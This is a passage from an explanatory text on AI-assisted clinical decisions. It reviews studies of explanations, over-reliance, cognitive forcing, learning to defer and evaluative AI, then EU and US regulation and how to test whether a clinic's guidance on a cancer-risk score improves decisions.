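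Even here the counterfactual doesn't show what to do. A trace can be unreadable because of a misplaced electrode, a fraying wire or a patient who moved, and a picture of a normal trace doesn't distinguish between them. The heat map can help only when the model flags an exam. On a realistic mix of exams, about a third of the flags were false alarms, which a technician might catch by looking at the highlighted part. But the model missed 58% of the unreadable exams, and the technician gets no heat map for those. The interviews recorded only preferences. The researchers had planned a trial to test whether the heat maps improved anyone's work, but had not yet run it.

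### Similar cases, rules and readable models

Software finds similar past cases by measuring the distance between this patient's record and every other record, then shows the closest few with their outcomes. The format is familiar because doctors already reason from remembered patients, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate a risk well. If the true risk is 14%, there is a 47% chance that none of five similar patients had cancer, and a clinician who sees five harmless cysts may be wrongly reassured. The larger count behind the score, 14 in 100, is better evidence. Similar cases are more useful for noticing what the record leaves out. If the clinician sees that the "similar" patients all had a scar and this one doesn't, she learns something about how the software defines similarity.

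A rule states conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output, such as "patients over 50 with a marker above 30 are high risk". The software tries combinations of conditions and keeps a short one for which the model gives that output often enough, say 95% of the time. It's easy to mistake this figure for the chance that a patient has the disease. Suppose 200 past patients met the conditions, the model put 190 of them above the 10% threshold, and 30 had cancer. The rule matches the model's output for 95% of these patients, but only 15% of them had cancer.

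Developers can build a model simple enough to read whole, such as a score sheet with five questions, instead of explaining a complicated one. The explanation is then faithful because it is the model itself. The individual weights can still puzzle people. In one apartment-pricing model with eight inputs, the total number of rooms had a negative weight, even though extra rooms don't make a home cheaper. The model also counted bedrooms, which overlap with total rooms, so neither weight means much without the other.

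### Do people catch more errors with a readable model?

That pricing model comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which tested the common belief that people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model had either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its full formula or only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions nearly always gave the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

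People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, even though in the first experiment they said they were more confident in it. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better to follow the model than to adjust its predictions.

The researchers also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see that figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't, even though one would expect the figure to help them spot the problem.

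The third experiment measured weight of advice, the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves after seeing it:

$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. A clinician who thinks the risk is 6%, sees a prediction of 14% and settles on 10% has given the model a weight of one half. The measure doesn't show whether the model deserved that weight. People gave about the same weight to the two-input formula as to the hidden eight-input model. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the prediction for the unusual apartment.

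The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that the harm disappeared because estimating the price before seeing any model made them look at the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the prediction more, and among them, seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. This fits the distraction explanation but doesn't prove it, since a warning could help people for other reasons.

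The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a doctor who uses the same score sheet every day may learn where it goes wrong. The study also doesn't show that hospitals should prefer models nobody can read. The researchers found their trick apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much bathrooms raised the predicted price, and a hospital's auditors could look for weaknesses in the same way. But a clinic shouldn't assume that showing the formula on the screen will make its staff more alert, and one line about what is unusual in the case may help more.

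### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Most experiments had found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone. If so, an explanation should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

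They tested this by having participants choose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and got more mazes right. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following it square by square was nearly as much work as solving the maze. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, whether or not they saw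 the highlighted path. This suggests that people accept bad advice partly to save effort.

The maze result is hard to apply to assessing a lump, because anyone can establish for certain whether a path through a maze is blocked, and the researchers built the explanations so that every error was visible. Real methods don't guarantee visible errors, and for this reason Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) excluded studies with a simulated AI from *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. A list that reads "+6 for age, +3 for the blood test, −5 for family history" contains nothing as easy to check as whether a path crosses a wall. All three contributions can be faithful to the model and look sensible even when the prediction is badly wrong.

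*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the prediction. On this view, earlier experiments often found no benefit because their explanations didn't allow verification. Fok adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation method, so better explanations may not help much.

### Reasons written by a language model

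A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for its prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict whether people earned more than a certain income and whether students would pass a course. It was right about 70% of the time. For the version of the explanations meant to be mildly persuasive, they told it to give a decision first and then argue for it briefly. The explanation therefore argues for a conclusion the model has already stated, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. For this reason, Sun treats faithfulness as a separate test.

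The 320 participants saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative. Their accuracy was about the same in all four groups. They followed the AI more often when they saw a narrative, but the increase was statistically significant only for neutral narratives. The extremely persuasive narratives had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone, and also slowed responses.

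People can follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate if their reliance rises more on its wrong predictions than on its right ones. Suppose the AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a narrative makes people follow it 10 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. They would gain seven correct answers and lose three. For accuracy to stay level, reliance must rise more than twice as much on the wrong predictions as on the right ones. The researchers found that the rise came substantially from wrong predictions, but they had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. A gain in accuracy of a point or two could also have gone unnoticed. The researchers generated narratives with newer models too and judged them similar enough to expect the same result, but did not test them on people.

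In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to judge eight claims of the kind that fact-checking websites investigate, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no reasons. Everyone could open the two documents on which the model had based its answer, so participants who saw reasons could check them. All participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

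| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. All three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions 68% of the time, more often than anything else. Some who saw reasons said they had found errors in the AI's logic by comparing the reasons with the documents.

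The experiment can't show that evidence works where explanations fail, because every participant had the documents and nobody knows how well they would have done without them. The researchers suggest that access to evidence may explain why their written reasons did not mislead people as such reasons had in earlier studies. This is plausible but rests on a comparison between different experiments. The last row of the table shows that people who saw reasons were less likely to read everything, so an explanation can replace some of the checking it is supposed to support. Some participants also took statistics in a document as a sign of a respectable source, although the researchers had removed all information about sources.

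### Persuasion or verification

Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easy to verify, as in the large mazes. This accounts for more of the results than the view that explanations mostly persuade. It explains why the highlighted path worked and the written one did not, although both described the same route. It also fits the proof that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner, who would solve the maze anyway. A person with limited time benefits from the highlighted path because it saves work. Some of the evidence does suggest persuasion. The narratives raised reliance without raising accuracy, and in the law school test experiment, an argument for the model's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong.

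The two views are compatible, though. When people can't check an explanation, as is the case for many predictions, its only effect may be to persuade them. The technician can look at the part of the heart trace that the heat map highlights and see whether it is readable, but the clinician has no similar way to check whether a 14% risk should have been 8%.

She can check the inputs to the score: whether the blood result is really this patient's, whether the radiologist measured the right lump, and whether "no family history" means that someone asked or that a nurse left the box empty. Correcting a wrong input improves the prediction without anyone having to judge the model. No experiment described here tested explanations for this purpose, but checking inputs is a more modest task than detecting the model's mistakes. Feature contributions are well suited to it because they show which facts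 are worth rechecking.

For the lump, the clinic could show the two or three recorded facts that moved the score most, each with its date and source, and a button to rerun the model if the clinician corrects or removes one. It could use counterfactuals to train new staff and to identify measurements worth repeating, and keep the full formula for auditors and anyone else who asks. If it uses a language model to summarise the reasons, every statement should link to the entry in the patient's record that supports it. The clinic should also count how often staff open those entries, because if they stop after a few weeks, they are relying on the summary without checking it.

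## Setting the order of judgement and the rules for overriding

After choosing what to show beside a score, a clinic still has to decide when the clinician sees the score and what she should do if she disagrees with it. If she sees the 14% before she examines the lump, she may examine it with that number in mind. If she sees it only after deciding that the lump is a cyst, she may defend her opinion even when the model's estimate is better. There are five main ways to set the timing and the rules for disagreement.

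| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| The score appears first | Delay, and scores that nobody reads | The clinician may never form a view of her own |
| The clinician judges first, then sees the score | A first impression shaped by the score | Time, and good advice that she rejects |
| The score appears on request | Interruptions, and irritation at unwanted advice | Those who most need the score may not ask for it |
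| The model settles some cases and passes on the rest | Staff time spent where staff add nothing | Whatever a clinician would have noticed in the settled cases |
| The software shows evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation | Fixation on one answer | Time, and the benefit of a good recommendation |

### Making people think first

Hospitals have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick decisions, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on people using an AI. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace for 75% of the meals.

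Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
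| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also did not clearly improve performance across all meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those meals should have added almost five points overall. The actual gain was one point, which implies that people in the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right. That difference may be chance, but one would expect it, since a person who questions every suggestion will sometimes reject a good one.

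The paper reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. But the only clear difference in average ratings between forcing designs and immediate suggestions was that people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is stronger evidence that preference and performance conflict. A clinic that chooses an arrangement by staff preference could easily choose the wrong one.

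Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a questionnaire about how much people enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effort. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so the groups benefited unequally only in the harder, two-part task.

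Experts may react differently. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies in which radiologists were less likely to use an AI's advice on X-rays if they had judged the images first, even though the AI was more accurate. Judging first seems to have made these radiologists rely on the AI too little instead of too much.

Recent experiments confirm that order and time affect how much an AI influences people, but they don't show that the influence is harmful. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed people's ratings more when shown before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's, and further under time pressure. These shifts may be reasonable, although the paper treats them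 as anchoring bias. Moving halfway is right if the two assessments are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, and an expert whose judgement suffers from haste may be right to rely more on the AI.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice. Findings from those experiments may not apply to a clinic that shows the score first.

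The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the clinic can choose between them on other grounds. Asking for the clinician's estimate first gives the clinic the record it needs to work out how much weight to give her judgement, and she could enter a percentage in a few seconds. But an alarm for cardiac arrest has to come before any estimate, because its purpose is to alert someone who does not yet suspect anything.

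### Letting the model settle some cases

A clinic could also let the model's recommendation stand in some cases and send only the others to a clinician. Researchers call this learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule for a task in which all mistakes are equally bad. The software should pass a case on if

$\max_y \Pr[Y=y \mid X=x] \le \Pr[M=Y \mid X=x]$

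Here $x$ is what the software has on record about the case, $Y$ is the true answer and $M$ is the person's answer. The left side is the chance that the model's best guess is right, and the right side is the chance that the person is right in cases with the same record. The case should go to whichever of the two has the lower expected error.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the clinic compares expected harm instead. Take the 100 imaginary patients from earlier who all scored about 14%. If the clinic applies its 10% threshold, all of them have a biopsy, and the 86 needless biopsies count as 86 units of harm. If the clinicians follow their own impressions, there are 30 needless biopsies and 4 missed cancers. A missed cancer counts as 9 needless biopsies, so the total is 30 + 4 × 9 = 66 units, and these patients should go to a clinician.

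Now suppose another 100 patients score 2%, and two of them have cancer. Applying the threshold means no biopsies and 2 × 9 = 18 units of harm. If clinicians would biopsy 15 of these patients and find one of the cancers, the total would be 14 + 9 = 23. The model's recommendation should stand, even without counting the clinicians' time, which Mozannar and Sontag's method can add to the total. But this policy misses one patient's cancer that a clinician would have found. The software can only estimate how well clinicians do on average with similar records, and this patient's record doesn't show that her lump would have felt wrong to the person examining her.

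Mozannar and Sontag show that the obvious way to build such a system can fail when the model is simple. This method trains the model as usual and then compares estimates of how often the model and the person are right in each sort of case. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained on everybody does badly on both groups because no single straight dividing line suits them. Training the model for the smaller group and passing everyone in the larger group to the expert would work better.

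Their method therefore treats "pass it on" as another possible answer alongside the diagnoses and trains the software to choose among all of them. To train it, developers need past cases that record both the true outcome and the expert's decision. The researchers used simulated experts in their chest X-ray tests, so the results don't show how the method would work with a real radiologist. A hospital's staff also change, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is part of newer work on systems with several experts who are not always the same.

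Staff should know why a case comes to them without a recommendation. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that a system may withhold advice because the model is uncertain, the task is difficult, the advice would be of little value, or because of who the user is. A clinician should take extra care when the model is uncertain, but perhaps not when its advice would be of little value, and can't tell from a blank space on the screen which reason applies.

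### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision software works like Bluster, and proposes an alternative, evaluative AI, that works like Prudence.

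His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one, and the doctor chooses which to explore. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine melanoma in the same way.

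Miller bases the proposal on research showing that experts tend to start with a hunch and then test it. In a study he cites of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation that comes only with reasons in its favour doesn't help with that search.

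He intends evaluative AI for infrequent, fairly serious decisions in which a person is accountable and has time to think. He accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. His design doesn't help with values, so the doctor still has to know how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to remove a harmless mole.

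Le, Miller and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They measured the weight of each piece of evidence as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so facts favouring an option have positive weights and facts against it have negative ones. The sliding lump, with a ratio of 0.4, would have a weight of −0.92 for cancer. In the main experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. A lower Brier score is better.

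| What participants saw | Followed the model when it was wrong | Rejected it when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The evidence for its prediction, but not the prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| The evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

Showing people evidence about every option gave the best Brier score and took no longer. But the researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow the model less. If the model were wrong about only 20 houses in 100 and people behaved the same way, replacing the recommendation with evidence would prevent about four wrong acceptances and cause about five wrong rejections. On these figures, the change improves accuracy only if the model is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

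Evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant whose reasons the researchers studied chose it, but the true price was high. The weights given to the evidence come from a model, so the model's mistakes can still affect people who don't see its conclusion.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against. The 375 German participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who could open the evidence had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for those without help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. These differences could be due to chance, especially with four estimates per person. Only 57 of the 91 people with access to the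 evidence opened it every time, although they were about ten seconds slower per decision than people without help.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. In their experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was similar with a recommendation, with evidence alone and with no help, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes. The researchers measured this with

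$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Z(H) + Z(F)\right]$

where $H$ is the share of real themes a person finds, $F$ is the share of false themes the person accepts, and $Z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who finds 80% of real themes and accepts 20% of false ones has a $c$ of 0. Someone who finds 50% and accepts 5% is about equally good at telling them apart but more cautious, with a $c$ of 0.82.

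Compared with no help, recommendations lowered $c$ by 0.19 to 0.34, including when people could also explore alternatives. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance, and decisions took 49 seconds each, compared with 29 with a plain recommendation. The reported tests compare each design only with no help, so they don't establish that evidence alone differs from a plain recommendation.

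Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and worry about forensic analysts who accuse the wrong person. Whether the shift is harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. Participants without help were very cautious and would have missed many real themes. A clinic that considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy would want such people to say yes more readily. But it should do this by openly setting a threshold, because a recommendation could push staff the same way even when false alarms are the worse mistake.

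Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, which proposes a formal system in which several models could supply evidence and counterarguments. This is a research agenda, and the experiments so far don't justify replacing a good recommendation with evidence alone. For the lump, the choice is mainly between waiting and a biopsy, so the clinic would do better to keep its recommendation and show the strongest recorded fact for each option. A doctor considering seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion has more to gain from Miller's design.

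### When to override

When staff depart from a recommendation, the clinic's response should depend on their reason. If the blood result belongs to someone else, the clinician should correct it and run the model again. If the patient dreads a biopsy more than the clinic allowed for when it set its threshold, she needs a different threshold, but the 14% risk estimate can stand. In the strict sense, a clinician overrides the model only when they claim to know something about this patient's risk that the score leaves out.

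The clinician earlier worked out how strong a sign has to be to overturn a score of 14%. For any score $p$ and threshold $t$, its likelihood ratio has to cross

$\frac{t/(1-t)}{p/(1-p)}$

For the clinic's threshold of 10%, this gives:

| Score | Recommendation | What would justify the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait | A sign at least 5.4 times as common in cancers as in harmless lumps |
| 5% | Wait | A sign at least 2.1 times as common in cancers |
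| 14% | Biopsy | A sign more than 1.5 times as common in harmless lumps as in cancers |
| 30% | Biopsy | A sign more than 3.9 times as common in harmless lumps |
| 60% | Biopsy | A sign more than 13.5 times as common in harmless lumps |

As before, the comparison should be among patients with similar scores. A moderately informative examination is enough to justify an override at 14%. At 60%, almost nothing she could feel with her fingers would be enough, so the clinic could require a second opinion for overrides at that level. The colleague should examine the patient before hearing the score or the first opinion, because otherwise the second opinion may only repeat the first.

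Many organisations ask staff to justify overriding a model's prediction but not following it. A busy clinician may then follow a score she doubts because overriding it means filling in a form. The clinic could ask for a one-line reason for every override and for a random sample of agreements.

### Written instructions

The rules are of little use if staff have to remember them from a training day. The draft below uses invented details and would fit on one page beside the score.

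| Subject | Draft instruction |
|---|---|
| Target | "The score is the chance that this patient's record will show a cancer diagnosis within a year. It does not measure how dangerous a cancer would be." |
| Population | "The developers used records of adults whom family doctors referred to three hospitals. Do not use the score for anyone who has already had cancer." |
| Inputs used | "Age, size of the lump on the scan, blood marker, family history." |
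| Inputs not used | "How the lump feels, past operations, anything the patient tells you today." |
| Threshold and costs | "We recommend a biopsy at 10% or above. This treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Ask whether the patient sees it that way." |
| Weak spots | "We have few records of patients under 40. Old scars can raise the score." |
| Disagreement | "Check the inputs, correct any mistake and run the score again. If you still disagree, name the fact that the score leaves out and check how strong it has to be. To wait at 30% or above, get a second opinion." |
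| Record | "Before you open the score, enter your own estimate. Afterwards, enter what you did and why. We will add the diagnosis later." |

Most of these lines require a decision from someone other than the software's developers. The developers know which inputs they used, but only the clinic can choose the cost ratio or decide who gives second opinions. Someone also has to update the page when the model changes.

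### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers, usually the developers, to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse its output.

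Article 26 applies to organisations that use such a system. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system's operation. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. For many uses, they must also tell people that the system is used in decisions about them. None of these articles requires an organisation to state its cost ratio or collect a first opinion, so a clinic could comply and still leave its staff unsure what to do at 14%.

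These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I (AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples under Annex III, and medical devices as an example under Annex I. A lender would have to comply eight months before a hospital whose cancer model is a high-risk medical device.

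American law starts from a different question, which is whether the software is a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal.
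2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the recommendation itself.

The cancer model fails the first criterion and is a device if it reads the scan directly, but if a radiologist measures the lump and types in the size, its status depends on the other criteria. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, gives a similar example from the guidance. Software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established facts such as blood pressure and smoking can be exempt, but it becomes a regulated device if it uses unvalidated inputs or predicts an imminent event.

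The January 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The first condition may not hold for a patient at 14%, for whom both waiting and a biopsy can be reasonable.

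### Blame without control

Both legal systems rely on a person who can check the output and reject it. Critics object that this person often takes the blame for a system she can't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls her a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight that policies expect of them, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look safe.

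The experiments give this objection considerable support. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who saw its suggestion immediately did far worse than people who had no AI. A doctor who saw the advice immediately would be legally free to reject it, but that freedom would protect few of her patients. The fourth American criterion is open to the same criticism, because software can make its reasons available even when nobody has time to review them.

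One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Benk and Miller cite an argument by Markus Langer and co-workers that overseers are effective safeguards only if their way of deciding reliably detects errors. The European requirement for competence, authority and support is a step towards this, although an organisation could meet it formally without making its oversight effective. Green would put the burden on institutions instead of leaving caseworkers to catch an algorithm's mistakes one at a time. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

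Removing clinicians altogether would also make some results worse. Among the imaginary patients at 14%, they reduced the total harm because they noticed things the model had missed. They had real control over those decisions, so it is fair to hold them responsible for using it carefully. Among the patients at 2%, their decisions increased the harm. If the clinic still makes a doctor sign off each of those scores, and one patient turns out to have cancer, the doctor will have to answer for a policy that she did not choose and could not have improved by overriding it. The people who set the threshold and decided which patients a clinician would see are responsible for that missed cancer.

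## Testing whether the guidance improves decisions

The clinic now has a threshold, a display and a page of instructions, but it doesn't know whether they improve decisions. Its clinicians may ignore the page, or they might have decided just as well with the score alone. The clinic can find out by giving the full guidance to some clinicians and only the score to others, then comparing how much harm follows from each group's decisions.

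### Setting up the test

1. Write down the possible actions, the possible outcomes and how bad each combination is, and tell the participants.
2. Measure how well clinicians do without the model, and how well the model does without clinicians.
3. Estimate the best result that anyone could get from the available information.
4. Decide at random who sees which display.
5. Compare the harm from the decisions. Measure reliance separately, to help explain the result.
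6. Keep measuring after the clinic adopts the guidance.

Researchers often neglect the first step. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that participants had decided badly, but only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know how they will be scored, how common the outcome is and how it relates to what they see. Without this, they guess at different goals, and researchers can't tell a poor decision from a good one aimed at a different goal.

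Suppose the clinic pays participants for each correct diagnosis but afterwards counts a missed cancer as being as bad as nine needless biopsies. A participant who waits when the chance of cancer is 14% will be right 86% of the time and earn the most money, but the clinic will record her choice as a mistake. The clinic should use the same scoring to pay participants and to judge their choices. If it asks for probabilities and pays by a rule that rewards honest ones, such as the Brier score, it can work out afterwards which decision each answer implies at any threshold.

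The mix of cases also affects the results. Cancers are rare, so a clinic may want to fill half the test with them. But if 10% of the clinic's patients have cancer and 50% of those in the test do, a patient in the test with a score of 14% has about a 59% chance of having it. Participants will then seem too reluctant to do biopsies because they believed the score the clinic gave them.

The table gives invented results for groups of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. As before, a needless biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 9.

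| Who decides | Needless biopsies | Missed cancers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without the model | 225 | 25 | 450 |
| The model, at a threshold of 10% | 170 | 20 | 350 |
| Clinicians with the score | 179 | 19 | 350 |
| Clinicians with the score and the guidance | 156 | 16 | 300 |
| An ideal decision-maker with the same information | 143 | 13 | 260 |

If the clinic compared only the first and fourth rows, it would credit the guidance with preventing 150 units of harm, but the score prevented 100 of those and the guidance prevented the other 50. Without the second row, the clinic wouldn't learn that clinicians who had only the score did no better than the model would have done alone.

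To help explain such a result, the clinic can calculate reliance loss and discrimination loss, which show whether the clinicians given only the score followed it too often or in the wrong cases. This requires their opinions from before they saw the score, but asking for an opinion first can change how people use advice. Every group that sees the score should therefore give an opinion first, or the clinic will be testing two changes at once.

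With only 1,000 patients in each group, a difference of 50 units could easily be due to chance, since three missed cancers account for 27 of those units. The clinic would need over 9,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size. It would need even more if it assigned each team to a single display, which it may have to do because clinicians who have read the guidance will remember it when they see later patients.

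A cheaper option is to have clinicians judge the same past cases, some with the guidance and some without, so that differences between patients matter less. But the clinicians can't examine these patients. Unless the notes describe findings such as how a lump feels, this kind of test leaves out the private information that clinicians are supposed to contribute.

### How much an explanation could help

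Before testing an explanation on people, a clinic can estimate how much it could help. Guo and colleagues define three values for this in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. The last column applies them to the imaginary clinic, treating the guidance as the explanation.

| Value | What it compares | Formula | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal decision-maker with all the facts, and one who knows only how common cancer is | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ | 900 − 260 = 640 |
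| Human-complementary | An ideal decision-maker with all the facts, and one who sees only what clinicians decided without the explanation | $R_X - R_{A^H}$ | 350 − 260 = 90 |
| Behavioural | Clinicians with the explanation, and clinicians without it | $B - B_{\neg E}$ | 350 − 300 = 50 |

Each $R$ is the average score of an ideal decision-maker, and each $B$ is the average score of real people. The subtractions assume that higher scores are better, so they must be reversed when the clinic measures harm. Someone who knows only that 10% of patients have cancer can't reduce harm below 900 units, which is the result whether she does a biopsy on everyone or on no one.

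The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. If every patient had nearly the same risk, this value would be close to zero, and no explanation could improve decisions much by helping clinicians tell patients apart. The human-complementary value is the value that remains after clinicians have used what they already know. In the imaginary clinic, it is 90, and the guidance achieved 50 of that 90.

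Calculating the human-complementary value requires the ideal decision-maker to treat each clinician's decision as evidence. Clinicians with only the score chose a biopsy for 260 patients, of whom 81 (31%) had cancer. Of the other 740 patients, 19 (2.6%) had it. The first rate is above the 10% threshold and the second is below it, so the ideal decision-maker makes the same choices as the clinicians, which results in 350 units of harm. If the clinicians have private information, the "facts" in the first two rows have to include their decisions as well as the model's inputs.

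Researchers need an experiment to measure the behavioural value, which can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only how common the outcome is. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, since the researchers could have improved the results just by telling people the overall rate.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

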